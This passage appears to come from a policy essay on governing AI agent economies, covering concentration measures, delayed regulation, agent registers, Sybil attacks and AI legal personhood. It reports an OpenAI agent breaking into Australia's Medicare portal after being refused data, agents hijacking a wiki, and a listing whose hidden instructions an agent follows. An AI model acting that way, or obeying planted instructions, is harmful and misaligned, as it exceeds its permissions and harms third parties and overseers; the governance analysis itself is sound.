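*Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (2026) reports that the top four participants' share in a live economy of agents stood at 97.2% on October 19. Agents there earn rewards by adding entries that attach to earlier ones, and the creator of the earlier entry also gets a return. The designers introduced a progressive tax, but it fell on the agent adding the new entry, while the earlier creator's return still grew with the number of additions. An agent whose old entries were popular could therefore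 keep collecting from newcomers. Early attention could turn into lasting income this way, although an economy with about two dozen places is too small to show how common that would be.

### Conventions that nobody chose

A group can also end up under a rule that no member chose. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), agents played a naming game. In each turn, two agents drawn at random from a group of 24 each picked a letter, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered only its last five turns and was not told that it belonged to a group. Whole groups still settled on a single letter, usually within 15 rounds, and groups of 200 did the same.

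Some letters won much more often than others, though all should have been equally likely to win. Sometimes the individual agents already had a preference, as when they overwhelmingly picked A from the full alphabet. In other cases they had no detectable preference. Given only Q and M, and no memory, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time, which is not significantly different from half, but groups of them still favoured M.

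The bias came from how the agents reacted to what had happened to them, so testing each agent before it joined would have found nothing wrong. An agent that failed to match twice, playing M and then Q, played M on its third turn 85% of the time. One that failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Small differences like this made M slightly more common by the third turn, and agents that met M more often then matched on it more often.

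Some of these conventions were also easy to overturn. The researchers let a group settle on one letter and then added agents that always played the other. In groups of 48 Llama 3 agents, one such agent, or 2% of the group, was enough to overturn a convention on the less favoured letter. Llama 2 groups needed as many as 67%. An earlier experiment with people had found a tipping point of about 25%.

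Little is at stake in choosing a letter of the alphabet, and the researchers did not test groups that mixed different models. But on the marketplace, the same process could determine how long buyers wait before cancelling a late order. Baronchelli describes such terms as having no author, because each firm authorised only its own agent's bargains, not the overall pattern. If a few agents that never change their terms can shift that pattern, then anyone able to enter a few such agents has some power over everyone else's terms, even without being the largest trader.

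### Measures of concentration, and what they miss

The simplest measure of power concentration is the top-k share, the fraction of power held by the k most powerful agents. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how the rest is divided.

The Gini coefficient is the average gap between pairs of agents, scaled to run from 0, when all have the same amount, to nearly 1, when one agent in a large group has everything. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) reports a Gini for activity of 0.84 on Moltbook and 0.47 on Reddit. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports almost the same figure for Moltbook and notes that it is higher than the Gini for income in practically any country.

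The Herfindahl index is the sum of the agents' squared shares. Dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of agents, which is how many agents with equal shares would produce the same index. The table shows both measures for four ways of dividing the marketplace's orders.

| Suppliers' shares of orders | Largest share | Gini | Herfindahl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 10% and 10% | 80% | 0.47 | 0.66 |
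| One with 50%, fifty with 1% each | 50% | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Two with 50% each | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| A hundred with 1% each | 1% | 0 | 0.01 |

The Gini coefficient is 0 for two equal suppliers and for a hundred, although falling out with one supplier harms a buyer far more when there are only two. The Herfindahl index reflects that difference, but it can be reassuringly low in a large group. In Venkatesh and Cui's 512-agent teams, the effective number of agents was 64% of the total, or about 328, which corresponds to a Herfindahl index of roughly 0.003, even though a tenth of the agents did 29% of the work.

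All three measures depend on what gets counted. On Moltbook, the Gini coefficient was 0.99 for upvotes and 0.60 for posts. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) counts interactions instead and finds that the top tenth of agents received nearly half, a large share but far less concentrated than 97% going to the top hundredth. The measures depend just as much on which participants count as separate. If the hundred small suppliers all belonged to one company, the Herfindahl index for owners would be 1.

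Some kinds of power do not show up in any measure of shares. Suppose three firms hold 49%, 49% and 2% of the votes on marketplace rules, and a simple majority decides. Any two of them can pass a rule, so the firm with 2% has as much say as the others. If changes needed everyone's consent, the firm with 2% could block any change. An agent with a veto might use it once a year and look almost idle otherwise. The operator would not appear in the table because it buys and sells nothing, but it could shut out every supplier listed there.

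SovSIM has an example of this blind spot. In a run that Borah describes, the GPT-4o king had been taking about $15 a round while the peasants took $12 each. The Gini for those amounts is 0.04, close to perfect equality. In the twelfth and last round, the king reasoned that it no longer needed to think about the future and took about $75, which it could have done in any earlier round.

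## Why the order of governance and power matters

In Borah's simulation, the $30 cap on what a boss could take was in force from the first round. In real agent societies, people are more likely to write such a cap after someone has taken too much and may be strong enough to block it.

### Growth during the delay

Suppose power grows by a factor of g each year, and a working rule takes L years from the moment someone first needs it. By the time the rule applies, power has grown by a factor of

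g^L

For example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in the capacity to run AI agents at 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, capacity would grow about tenfold (4.6^1.5) if a rule took effect 18 months late, and about 1.5-fold (4.6^0.25) if it took effect three months late. To keep growth below twofold, the rule would have to be working within about five and a half months.

The result depends heavily on what we count.

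| What grows | Growth in a year | In 3 months | In 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 2.6-fold | 1.3-fold | 4.2-fold |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6-fold | 1.5-fold | 9.9-fold |
| Number of near-frontier AIs that could run at once | 25-fold | 2.2-fold | 125-fold |

The last row comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which multiplies 2.5-fold yearly growth in the hardware for running models by a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency. Extrapolating from short bursts of growth gives even higher estimates. Epoch AI also finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month. That rate can't last, since eighteen months of it would mean 262,000-fold growth.

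None of these rows measures power. The marketplace operator can gain a great deal of power by changing its ranking, without adding any chips, while a tenfold increase in agents spread across thousands of rival firms might give none of them more power over the others. Epoch AI also judges that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so the world total is a poor guide even to what the leading developers have. Power can also change suddenly. On the day the hospital group closes its purchasing office, the operator's power over it rises sharply, though nothing on the operator's computers has changed. The formula is useful for comparing delays, but not for forecasting who will be in charge.

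It also leaves out the overseers. A delay would matter much less if their ability to check agents grew as fast as the agents' power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a reason to doubt that it will: faster technology does little to speed up human thought or the timetables of institutions. Had the technology and politics of the past century unfolded ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Overseers can use agents too, and an agent could read a year of marketplace records overnight, but a parliament would still need to meet and vote.

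### Where the time goes

The delay has five parts: noticing a problem, disclosing it to someone who can act, deciding what to do, building the rule, and enforcing it. Because growth compounds, saving a month in any part has the same effect. With 4.6-fold growth a year, saving a month cuts the growth before the rule applies by about 12%.

A breach of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, shows how the early parts of gaining power can combine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then broke into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

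| Part of the delay | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | OpenAI's security team recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of past agent runs | Up to 54 days |
| Disclosing | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10 | At least 29 days |
| Deciding | Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability on September 15; the prime minister's office heard about it four days later | 9 days |
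| Building and enforcing | The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027 | Unfinished |

The email sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox for tip-offs from the public before a daily check. The cybersecurity team began to test the claim only after the weekend. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials on September 22. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public two days later. He dated it to July 18, but the tabled documents put it a month earlier, and OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), also places it in June.

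The government closed the portal and moved the data within two weeks of the email, but a general rule takes longer. If the planned law took effect on the first day of 2027, a little over six months would have passed since the breach, enough for 2.3-fold growth at Epoch AI's rate. If it took effect on the last day of that year, the delay would be about 18 months and the growth about tenfold.

A duty to report within three days of noticing the breach would have shortened the delay by at least 26 days. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, because the deadline depends on when someone notices, and a developer that must report whatever it finds has a reason to search less carefully. No Australian agency had detected the breach itself. A reporting duty would work better alongside a requirement to search, or outside access to the records of what agents did.

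Another disclosure also came late. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. In both cases, the company whose agents caused the incident had the best evidence of it and chose when to share that evidence.

The Medicare delay did little damage. The government reported that the agent had accessed no personal information, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the data "not particularly sensitive". A worse breach might have made OpenAI move faster once its security team had recorded it, but would hardly have shortened the 54 days before that.

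### Why a late rule may not work

Governing agent societies early prevents the harm that would occur during a delay. The stronger reason to act early is lock-in, which means that correction becomes harder as people and organisations arrange their affairs around a system. Growth alone doesn't make a late rule useless, and without lock-in a rule might work as well on a large agent society as on a small one.

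Lock-in is partly dependence. Once the hospital group has no purchasing office of its own, a regulator that wants to suspend the operator has to consider how the hospitals will buy supplies without it. The hospital group might oppose the suspension even though the operator has been overcharging it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues more generally that by the time people know enough to design good controls, "constituencies that have accreted around the technology" stand in the way.

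The problem is worse when the operator also controls the records. To prove that the ranking favours the operator's own supplier, an investigator needs old rankings, bids and delivery times. If only the operator has these records, the investigator must ask the operator for evidence against itself, and buyers can't easily leave.

The operator can also gain influence over the people who write the rules by paying lobbyists, lending experts to the committee drafting the standard, and warning that new rules will hurt its customers. Ownership can also change quickly. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) notes that Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, less than three months after its launch. Meta now controls a place where agents belonging to many thousands of people meet, and anyone who wants to change its rules has to deal with the company.

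L therefore tends to grow as power does, so waiting is worse than the simple formula implies. Suppose that a rule giving every buyer a copy of its own records would take three months today, but 18 months if work on it began a year from now, because the operator would fight it. Acting today allows 1.5-fold growth before the rule takes effect, while waiting a year allows 4.6^2.5, or about 45-fold. These delays are invented, but any similar pair would produce a large gap.

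### The Collingridge dilemma

Long before AI agents, Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described the difficulty of choosing when to act. To avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know about them and still be able to change the technology. In a passage reproduced by the Technology Liberation Front (2018), Collingridge wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, the technology has become so much a part of the economy and social life that change is "expensive, difficult and time-consuming".

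Collingridge proposed keeping technologies correctable, so that people can still change course if they turn out to be wrong. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

Agent societies ease one side of the dilemma, the difficulty of foreseeing a technology's effects early. Researchers can run a simulated market of agents in an afternoon and change its rules the next day, which nobody could do with the car economy in 1900. The July attack also left them a detailed record to study while groups of that kind were still rare. Such evidence is limited, since the simulated town in Nepal behaved differently whenever its researchers changed the model. The other side, the difficulty of changing a technology once it is established, may be harder to manage than in Collingridge's examples, because a firm can hand its purchasing to agents in a month, while a road network takes decades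 to build.

### Forbidding, slowing or governing early

Banning lasting agent societies altogether would prevent lock-in if it worked, because no society would last long enough for anyone to depend on it, but it is hard to decide what to ban. A law against all digital institutions would prohibit electronic auctions that have operated harmlessly for years. A narrower law against deliberately connecting agents would not have covered the July group, whose members were supposed to be working alone. People would also have to notice breaches and enforce the ban, so it has its own L. A ban makes more sense for particular uses where an inspector can check compliance and little of value is lost, such as forbidding agents in a hacking test to share any storage.

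Slowing growth lowers g instead. If limits on chips or permissions cut growth from 4.6-fold to 2.6-fold a year, an 18-month delay would allow 4.2-fold growth instead of tenfold. Getting the rule working in about 11 months, with growth unchanged, would have the same effect. The logarithm of g^L is L × log g, so cutting either L or log g by the same proportion reduces total growth equally. But in practice, a general limit slows useful agents along with dangerous ones, and the extra time helps little unless someone uses it to write and test rules. A general limit also does nothing about jumps in power, like the one that follows when a hospital closes its purchasing office.

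Governing early shortens L, and a rule in place before anyone needs it reduces L to zero. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some safeguards, including agreements to share power and reforms of slow institutions, are feasible only if work on them starts before rapid growth does. For example, it proposes spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties.

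Ghoroghi draws on an argument by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock that helps explain why the order matters. People who disagree about particular outcomes can sometimes agree on rules if none of them knows what position they will end up in. Before the marketplace opens, every supplier has a reason to support equal treatment in the rankings, since any of them might be ranked last. Once one supplier has half the orders, it knows how the rule would affect it and no longer has that reason to support it.

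These responses can work together. Staged authority, for example, slows an agent society's growth until its controls pass stated tests.

### The case for acting while agent societies are simple

Ruan makes the most direct case for governing early, based partly on a survey of OpenClaw, an open network of agents that different people run independently. Using a theory by the sociologist Talcott Parsons, Ruan listed 16 institutions that an agent society ought to have, such as courts and a system for certifying skills. For each, Ruan asked whether it had technical infrastructure, whether it actually operated, whether it worked with the others, and whether it rested on stated principles.

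As of March 2026, Ruan could answer yes to only 12 of the 64 questions (19%). Nine institutions had some infrastructure and three had working mechanisms, but none coordinated with the others or rested on stated principles. OpenClaw could scan for malicious software but had no body to hear appeals. When a breach at Moltbook exposed the access tokens of 1.5 million agents, those affected had no way to seek a remedy within the network.

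Ruan sees this emptiness as a shrinking opportunity. The technical standards agents use to find and pay one another are settling but still not final, and no firm dominates the agent economy. Ruan compares this with 1998, when the internet had about 150 million users and ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, was founded. Ruan argues that institutions set up before habits become fixed last longer than those set up afterwards. The market is unlikely to build these institutions, because developers earn money from payment systems and wallets but nothing from an appeals court. Ruan estimates that the first institutions would cost $1 million to $5 million a year, compared with about $150 million for ICANN.

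The survey is better evidence that governance is missing than that early governance lasts. A low score on Ruan's own checklist does not show that the missing institutions would prevent harm. Ruan argues that the gaps are not just a sign of youth, since dozens of independent teams left the same ones, but many of those teams' projects were also young. ICANN is a single favourable case, and Ruan concedes that it had the US government behind it, which an open network of agents would not. Early design choices do last, including bad ones, as the internet's history also shows. Email's early protocol had no reliable way to check who had sent a message, and engineers have spent decades adding checks to a system that everyone already used.

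### Objections to early rules

Critics can fairly object that early rules will address the wrong problem. Someone drafting rules before July 2026 might well have planned for a single agent seizing control and been poorly prepared for 700 agents that joined an attack because it looked useful. The best reply is to start with narrow rules that help in many situations. Giving buyers copies of their own records and setting developers a deadline for reporting breaches would help whether the next problem is a dishonest operator, a price-fixing ring or something nobody has thought of. Such rules leave many dangers uncovered, but they preserve the evidence and the freedom to leave that people would need to deal with those dangers.

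Rules could also protect firms that are already large. An audit costing $500,000 a year would take 10% of the revenue of a marketplace that earns $5 million, but only 0.05% for one that earns $1 billion. Large firms also have the staff to sit on drafting committees. Ruan accepts this danger and warns that whoever decides what counts as a working institution gains power over everyone else. Exempting small marketplaces would reduce the cost problem, but an operator could then split itself on paper into several small ones, so the exemption would have to depend on the combined size of all marketplaces under common ownership.

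Early rules may also give false assurance. Services Australia had an inbox for security warnings and a daily routine for checking it, but a report about a break-in by an AI agent still took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Ruan adds that half a system can be worse than none. If a marketplace can expel traders but has no appeals process, an honest supplier expelled by mistake may have no way to challenge the decision, and others may assume it was deserved. A regulator could test for such failures by sending a false alarm through the inbox or filing an appeal on behalf of a made-up supplier, then timing the response.

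Some early rules will be mistaken, so early rules should be reversible and should expire unless renewed. An expiry date makes a rule's supporters show that it still works. Without one, a bad rule can become hard to remove as auditors and compliance departments come to depend on it.

But expiry dates can also help the powerful. If the rule that gives buyers copies of their records lapses after three years, an operator that has grown tenfold by then can end it by delaying the renewal vote, without having to repeal it.

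Ghoroghi's version of a test by Buchanan and Tullock can help decide which rules should lapse. It compares the worst harm people could suffer if those present can easily change a rule with the worst harm from the rigidity and delay if the rule is hard to change. Suppose that repealing the records rule could, at worst, leave a hospital without gloves and cost it $5 million, while keeping an outdated version could cost the operator $200,000. That rule should be hard to remove. A five-day delivery deadline might instead be allowed to expire and come up for renewal, if relaxing it would do little harm to anyone but being unable to relax it during a port strike could lead to $2 million in cancelled orders. The test doesn't show how to find these figures, and the operator will probably have its own estimate of what a hospital loses when it runs out of gloves.

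## Tying every agent to someone who answers for it

A spending cap or reporting deadline does little good if nobody has to answer when an agent breaks it. The hospital group could delete an agent that had run up fines and start another the same afternoon. Most designs for agent societies therefore link every agent to a principal that a court can hold responsible.

How hard it is to tie every agent to someone who answers for it depends on where the agents meet. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. An organisation that runs every agent itself can keep its own list of them. Organisations that share a marketplace have to agree on what the list contains and who keeps it. The open internet has no central authority, so no single body can make every agent join a list.

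### The life of a membership

Suppose the hospital group puts a new purchasing agent on the marketplace. The table lists each step of the agent's membership, from start to finish, and the record that step should leave.

| Step | What happens | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The group applies for a place for its agent | The agent's number, the date, and who hosts the agent |
| Proof of identity | The agent signs a test message with its secret key | The matching public key and the model behind the agent |
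| Link to a principal | A manager accepts responsibility on the group's behalf | The group's legal name, the manager's signature, and who controls the group |
| Grant of permissions | The group lets the agent spend $50,000 a month on medical supplies | The limit, its purpose and its expiry date |
| Delegation | The agent hires another agent to compare prices | Both agents' signatures, both principals, and the permissions passed on |
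| Transfer | The group sells a clinic along with the clinic's agent | Both principals' consent, and who pays for earlier orders |
| Suspension | The registrar freezes the agent after a fraud report | Who ordered the freeze, the reason, and a review date |
| Removal | The group retires the agent | When the key stopped working, and any unfinished orders |

The link to a principal matters most. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal registries of agents, would bar an agent from registration while its ownership was ambiguous. Some commercial identity products already have an "owner" field, but the proposal treats it as an operational label that a registry must still tie to a legal person. An entry such as "purchasing team" may help an engineer find someone to call, but a supplier can't sue the team because it isn't a legal person.

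Responsibility is most easily lost when an agent changes hands. *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes "identity shedding", in which an agent keeps its money and abilities but drops the identity that carries its debts and penalties. The paper proposes preventing this with credentials that nobody can transfer. But a firm needs to be able to sell a clinic with its agent. The register could allow that by keeping the agent's number and history and changing only the principal. The seller would remain liable for orders placed before the sale.

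### What a signature proves

As with the signed messages of July 2026, a valid signature on an order proves that the signer controlled a secret key. It also shows that nobody has altered the order since it was signed, which makes it harder for the hospital group to disown.

*AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, points out that a valid credential cannot prove that an agent is doing what its principal intended. If a dishonest supplier hides instructions in a product listing and the hospital group's agent follows them, the agent will still sign the resulting order with its real key.

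A signature also doesn't show that there is only one agent. Hundreds of copies can run at once under a single identity and present the same credential, which would inflate any vote that counted them separately. The model can also change while the key stays the same, so an auditor who tested an agent in March might be dealing with something quite different in April. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists a swapped model as a threat. Tying each key to one piece of hardware would make copying harder, but it would not reveal that one owner had a hundred such machines.

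### One owner with a hundred agents

In a Sybil attack, one party registers many identities and passes them off as independent. Suppose surgical gloves are scarce and the marketplace limits each agent to 10 units a week. An owner with 100 agents can buy 1,000 units, while a hospital with one agent can buy 10.

If the cap applies to the principal instead, the owner gets 10 units. But the owner can divide the agents among five new companies and get 5 × 10 = 50. So a single cap has to cover all affiliated principals, meaning those under common control, and the five companies then share 10 units.

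The owner can gain votes the same way. If 100 other firms each have one agent, an owner with 100 agents casts 100 of the 200 votes despite being one of 101 owners.

*On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) defines a Sybil as any identity whose principal already controls another. By that definition, a hospital that openly runs three purchasing agents has Sybils, which is harmless unless the agents are counted as if they had different owners. A register should therefore let firms have as many agents as they need, provided it records who owns them.

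Charging a registration fee for each identity is one defence that does not require knowing who owns an agent. If each unit of gloves brings a profit of $20, an extra agent is worth $200 a week, so the fee would have to exceed $2,000 to deter someone who expected ten weeks before getting caught. The school caterer would also have to pay that fee for its one honest agent.

Another defense against false identities is to give newcomers little influence until they have earned a reputation. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, takes this approach and shows that m false identities can add influence only in proportion to m × w, where w is a newcomer's minimum weight. If a newcomer counts for a hundredth of an established agent, 1,000 newcomers have as much influence as ten established agents. Creating false identities costs almost nothing, and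 by the paper's own account, a waiting period is a weak barrier against a patient attacker.

Reputations can also be easy to fake. *AgentValve* (2026) examines ERC-8004, a proposed standard for open registries of agents, which has been live on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. Feedback in these registries rarely comes with evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. On each blockchain measured, one top rating was enough to raise the median rated agent's trust score above 90.

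The main alternative is to check the principals. Biometric scans can help show that two people are different, but as *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains, they can't do the same for software that anyone can copy, and no current standard guarantees that two agents are distinct. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes verifying the human principal and attaching the agents to that person. It claims this prevents Sybil attacks "by construction" among registered agents, which seems too strong. An owner could pay 99 strangers to register in their own names, and all of them would pass the check. Still, this is riskier than copying an agent 99 times, because the owner would have to find 99 willing people, any of whom might reveal the scheme.

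Companies are harder to check than people. If the rule treats two companies as affiliated when one owns more than half of the other, some owners will hold 49% to avoid the rule. The registrar would also need to look at who appoints the directors, who pays for the computing and who holds the agents' keys.

### When no principal is left

Suppose the school caterer closes without telling the marketplace. Its agent still has $30,000 in its account and a year of prepaid computing, so it keeps ordering food for schools that no longer expect any. An agent that earns fees and pays its own bills could run much longer without a principal.

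It is hard to say how common such agents are. Ruan cites a count of over 770,000 registered agents on Moltbook, of which about 12% were active during the period studied, but activity is not a reliable sign that an agent has an attentive owner. The simplest way to find out is to make every principal confirm its responsibility at regular intervals. With a 90-day interval, an agent could still lose its principal and keep trading for up to 90 days before anyone noticed.

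There are three main ways to deal with an agent whose principal does not reply:

- **Default suspension** is the cheapest. The agent stops trading until someone takes responsibility for it, and nobody has to be found first. But a supplier may already have shipped $8,000 of food, and an honest principal might miss the deadline because of a broken email system.
- **A responsible trustee** could take over the agent, cancel or complete its orders and settle its debts. This handles unfinished business much better than suspension does. However, few people would want the job if the account were empty, and one trustee could not look after 10,000 agents with any care.
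- **A compulsory deposit** pays victims even if the owner never turns up. It does not stop the agent, and it weighs most heavily on small firms.

They work best in that order. The registrar would suspend the agent as soon as the deadline passed, and a trustee would take over within a few days. From a $10,000 deposit, the trustee could take a $1,500 fee, pay the supplier its $8,000 and return $500 to the caterer's heirs. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), a design for an agent economy on a blockchain, combines two of these elements. Agents put money at stake, and software can freeze suspect work without waiting for a human.

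The marketplace can refuse a suspended agent's orders, but an agent with its own money could trade elsewhere. Suspension would therefore work only if the companies that host agents and hold their accounts were required to check the register and act on suspensions.

### Subagents in other countries

The hospital group's agent might hire a price-comparison agent in a second country, which hires a translation agent in a third. If the translation agent mistakes a box of gloves for a pallet and the hospital group refuses to pay, the supplier could pursue three possible principals under three legal systems.

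The records can at least show who instructed whom. *AI Identity* suggests research on signing schemes in which every agent commits to both the principal above it and the agent it delegates to. An investigator could follow the signatures from the mistaken order back to the hospital group, and a missing signature would show where the chain broke.

Permissions also need to shrink, or at least not grow, as agents pass them on. An agent with $10,000 to spend might tell each of five subagents that it can spend up to $10,000, which makes $50,000 in total. The marketplace should count all their spending against the original $10,000 limit. When it suspends an agent, it should also suspend everything the agent has delegated, or the agent could carry on through its subagents.

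In *AgentCity*, every agent traces back to a human through an inherited ownership chain. This is simple when an agent creates its own subagents, but harder when it hires someone else's agent. The most practical rule for outsiders is probably to make the first principal answer for the whole chain. The glove supplier would sue the hospital group, which could try to recover the money from the owners of the other two agents. The hospital group would then have a reason to hire carefully, but it might also stop using small foreign services that it can't easily check.

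### Identity standards and the law in 2026

Much of the technology for such records already exists. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that the standards for digital identifiers and for credentials that others can verify are mature, but that no widely trusted organisation issues them to agents. The paper calls for something comparable to Let's Encrypt, the non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites.

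In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an early stage of work on agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper published in February, describes a possible project. NIST (2026) asked the public how to identify agents, authorise and audit what they do, and prevent anyone from later denying an action. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a November 10 talk by a co-author of the concept paper, reports over 600 formal responses. The talk was still about feedback and next steps.

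Several American states have moved faster on a different question, whether an AI system can be a legal person. A legal person, such as a company, can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Idaho ruled this out for AI in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that Tennessee's governor signed a similar law in April 2026.

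The bills go beyond contracts and property. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, as introduced, would declare AI systems nonsentient and prohibit them from obtaining legal personhood. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would exclude them from the definition of "person" and from marriage. A Kentucky legislator has proposed barring anyone from using AI as a shield from criminal liability, as James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*. The Kentucky proposal comes closer to the problem on the marketplace, because denying personhood to the caterer's abandoned agent does not settle who will pay the supplier.

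Argentina has been debating companies that run largely on software. According to El Cronista, its current law recognises a company only if people, or legal entities that people represent, are behind it. In May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill that would let companies use AI to make administrative decisions. The bill would also recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, which operate partly or wholly through code on a shared ledger.

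ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) quotes experts who fear that the bill would turn Argentina into a laboratory of artificial impunity. It also overstates the bill by saying that it gives AI legal personality. The legal person would be the organisation, which article 260 requires humans to administer.

By then the government had already made a concession. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party in the Senate, announced in August, while the bill was still in committee, that automated companies would need a responsible natural or legal person. This leaves a gap because a legal person can be a company, so a second company could answer for the first and a third for the second. Someone would still have to check that the chain ended with a human. A rival bill in the lower house, the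 Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, covers automated companies too, but also provides for identifying companies' real owners.

### Whether agents should have limited legal status

Limited legal status might only let an agent hold a deposit and be a defendant in court, without giving it a vote or a right to life. Chaffer and colleagues favour treating personhood as a practical means of making agents identifiable, answerable and revocable. They compare agents with ships, which maritime law has long held liable in their own right because the owners might be unknown or far away.

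The comparison with a ship is helpful but has a weak point. A ship is a useful defendant because a court can hold it in port and sell it to pay the creditors. A seized agent may be worth nothing, and its owner may have another copy. The agent has nothing to pay creditors with unless someone has required it to keep a deposit.

Opponents among lawmakers and legal experts worry that companies would use AI's legal status to escape responsibility, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. A paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, presented in Solum's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), explains how they could do this. New AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can spread its business over many of them and leave little money in each.

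Suppose an owner has $1 million and 100 agents, and one agent causes $500,000 of harm. If one company owns all the agents, the victims can recover everything. If each agent is a separate legal person with $10,000, they recover $10,000, or 2%. If the law raises the minimum capital for each entity to $50,000, the owner can form 20 entities with five agents each, and the victims still lose 90% of what they are owed.

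Zucca also argues that many entities run on the same model, so one defect can cause harm through all of them at once. If each of the 100 agents caused $50,000 of harm, the total would be $5 million, and the owner's entire $1 million would cover only a fifth of it. Insurance would normally spread such losses, but it only works if most policyholders don't make claims at the same time. In Zucca's view, the developer's incentive to prevent harm then matters most, yet the developer bears only a small part of the cost under current liability rules.

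In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) oppose any legal personhood for AI and recommend registration and control by natural persons. They argue that today's AI systems are unlikely to be conscious. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills to exclude AI from personhood in 12 states since 2022 and argues for keeping the options open. The Regulatory Review objects that the state laws close the question permanently, although a legislature can repeal them.

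Some opponents fear that rights would prevent people from switching off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that American law would allow a reversible suspension even of a system with full personhood, as long as its weights and state were kept in storage. If they are right, a much weaker status should not prevent default suspension either, but courts have not tested the argument.

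For the marketplace, the case for giving agents legal status is weak as long as they have owners. A compulsory deposit gives victims the same money without limiting what they can claim from the owner. Legal status might help when an agent has its own funds and no traceable owner, because a court could order payment directly from those funds. Even then, any owner who later turns up should also be liable.

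### Who keeps the register

A register that names everyone behind an agent could reveal a great deal about them. A person's agent might buy medicine for an illness they have not told their employer about, or look for a lawyer to sue that employer. The public version could show only a number for each agent, with the owner's name sealed unless a court orders its release. The registrar would still have to know which numbers belong to the same owner to enforce a limit on how many agents each owner can have.

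Giving each owner a different number on every marketplace would make people harder to track, but it would also weaken the cap. An owner could buy 10 units on each of ten marketplaces, 100 in total, without any marketplace noticing. Privacy should probably matter more than the cap for ordinary purchases, but there is a good case for letting the registrar compare owners across marketplaces for scarce medical supplies.

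The registrar also has power over every member, since an agent that loses its registration can't trade. If the marketplace operator keeps the register, it could suspend a rival supplier, then apologise after the hospital group had ordered elsewhere. Ruan and Zhang give the job to a Registrar agent that cannot vote or hold a stake. But the system's designers install that agent at the start and postpone letting members elect it.

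*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes an independent registry whose operator answers to a court or regulator. It also proposes an open record format, so that more than one registry could issue identities and members could switch if a registrar treated them badly. Governments may also disagree about who controls registration. In *Resolución Nº 14*, the senate of the Argentine province of Corrientes defended provincial powers against several articles of the national companies bill, including the one on registration.

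Competing registries bring back the Sybil problem unless they compare their records. If four registries did not compare records, the glove buyer could register once with each and collect 40 units. The registries could detect matches without exchanging names by sharing only a coded version of each owner's identity, but whoever ran the matching service would also need oversight.

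## Rules that agents cannot rewrite

A register shows who is responsible for an agent, but the agent can still overspend, deliver late or fix prices. The marketplace can deal with such acts in three ways. It can put a rule in the agent's prompt, the written instructions given to a model before it acts. It can build its software so that the forbidden act fails. Or it can let the act happen and impose a sanction afterwards.

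### Asking, preventing and punishing

Suppose the hospital group's agent may spend $50,000 a month. If that limit appears only in the prompt, the agent may misread it or decide that an urgent order justifies an exception. A payment system that refuses any order that would take the month's total over $50,000 enforces the limit whatever the agent decides. A fine would also discourage overspending, but only after the money was spent. Prevention is best here because software can add up the month's orders instantly, without any judgment.

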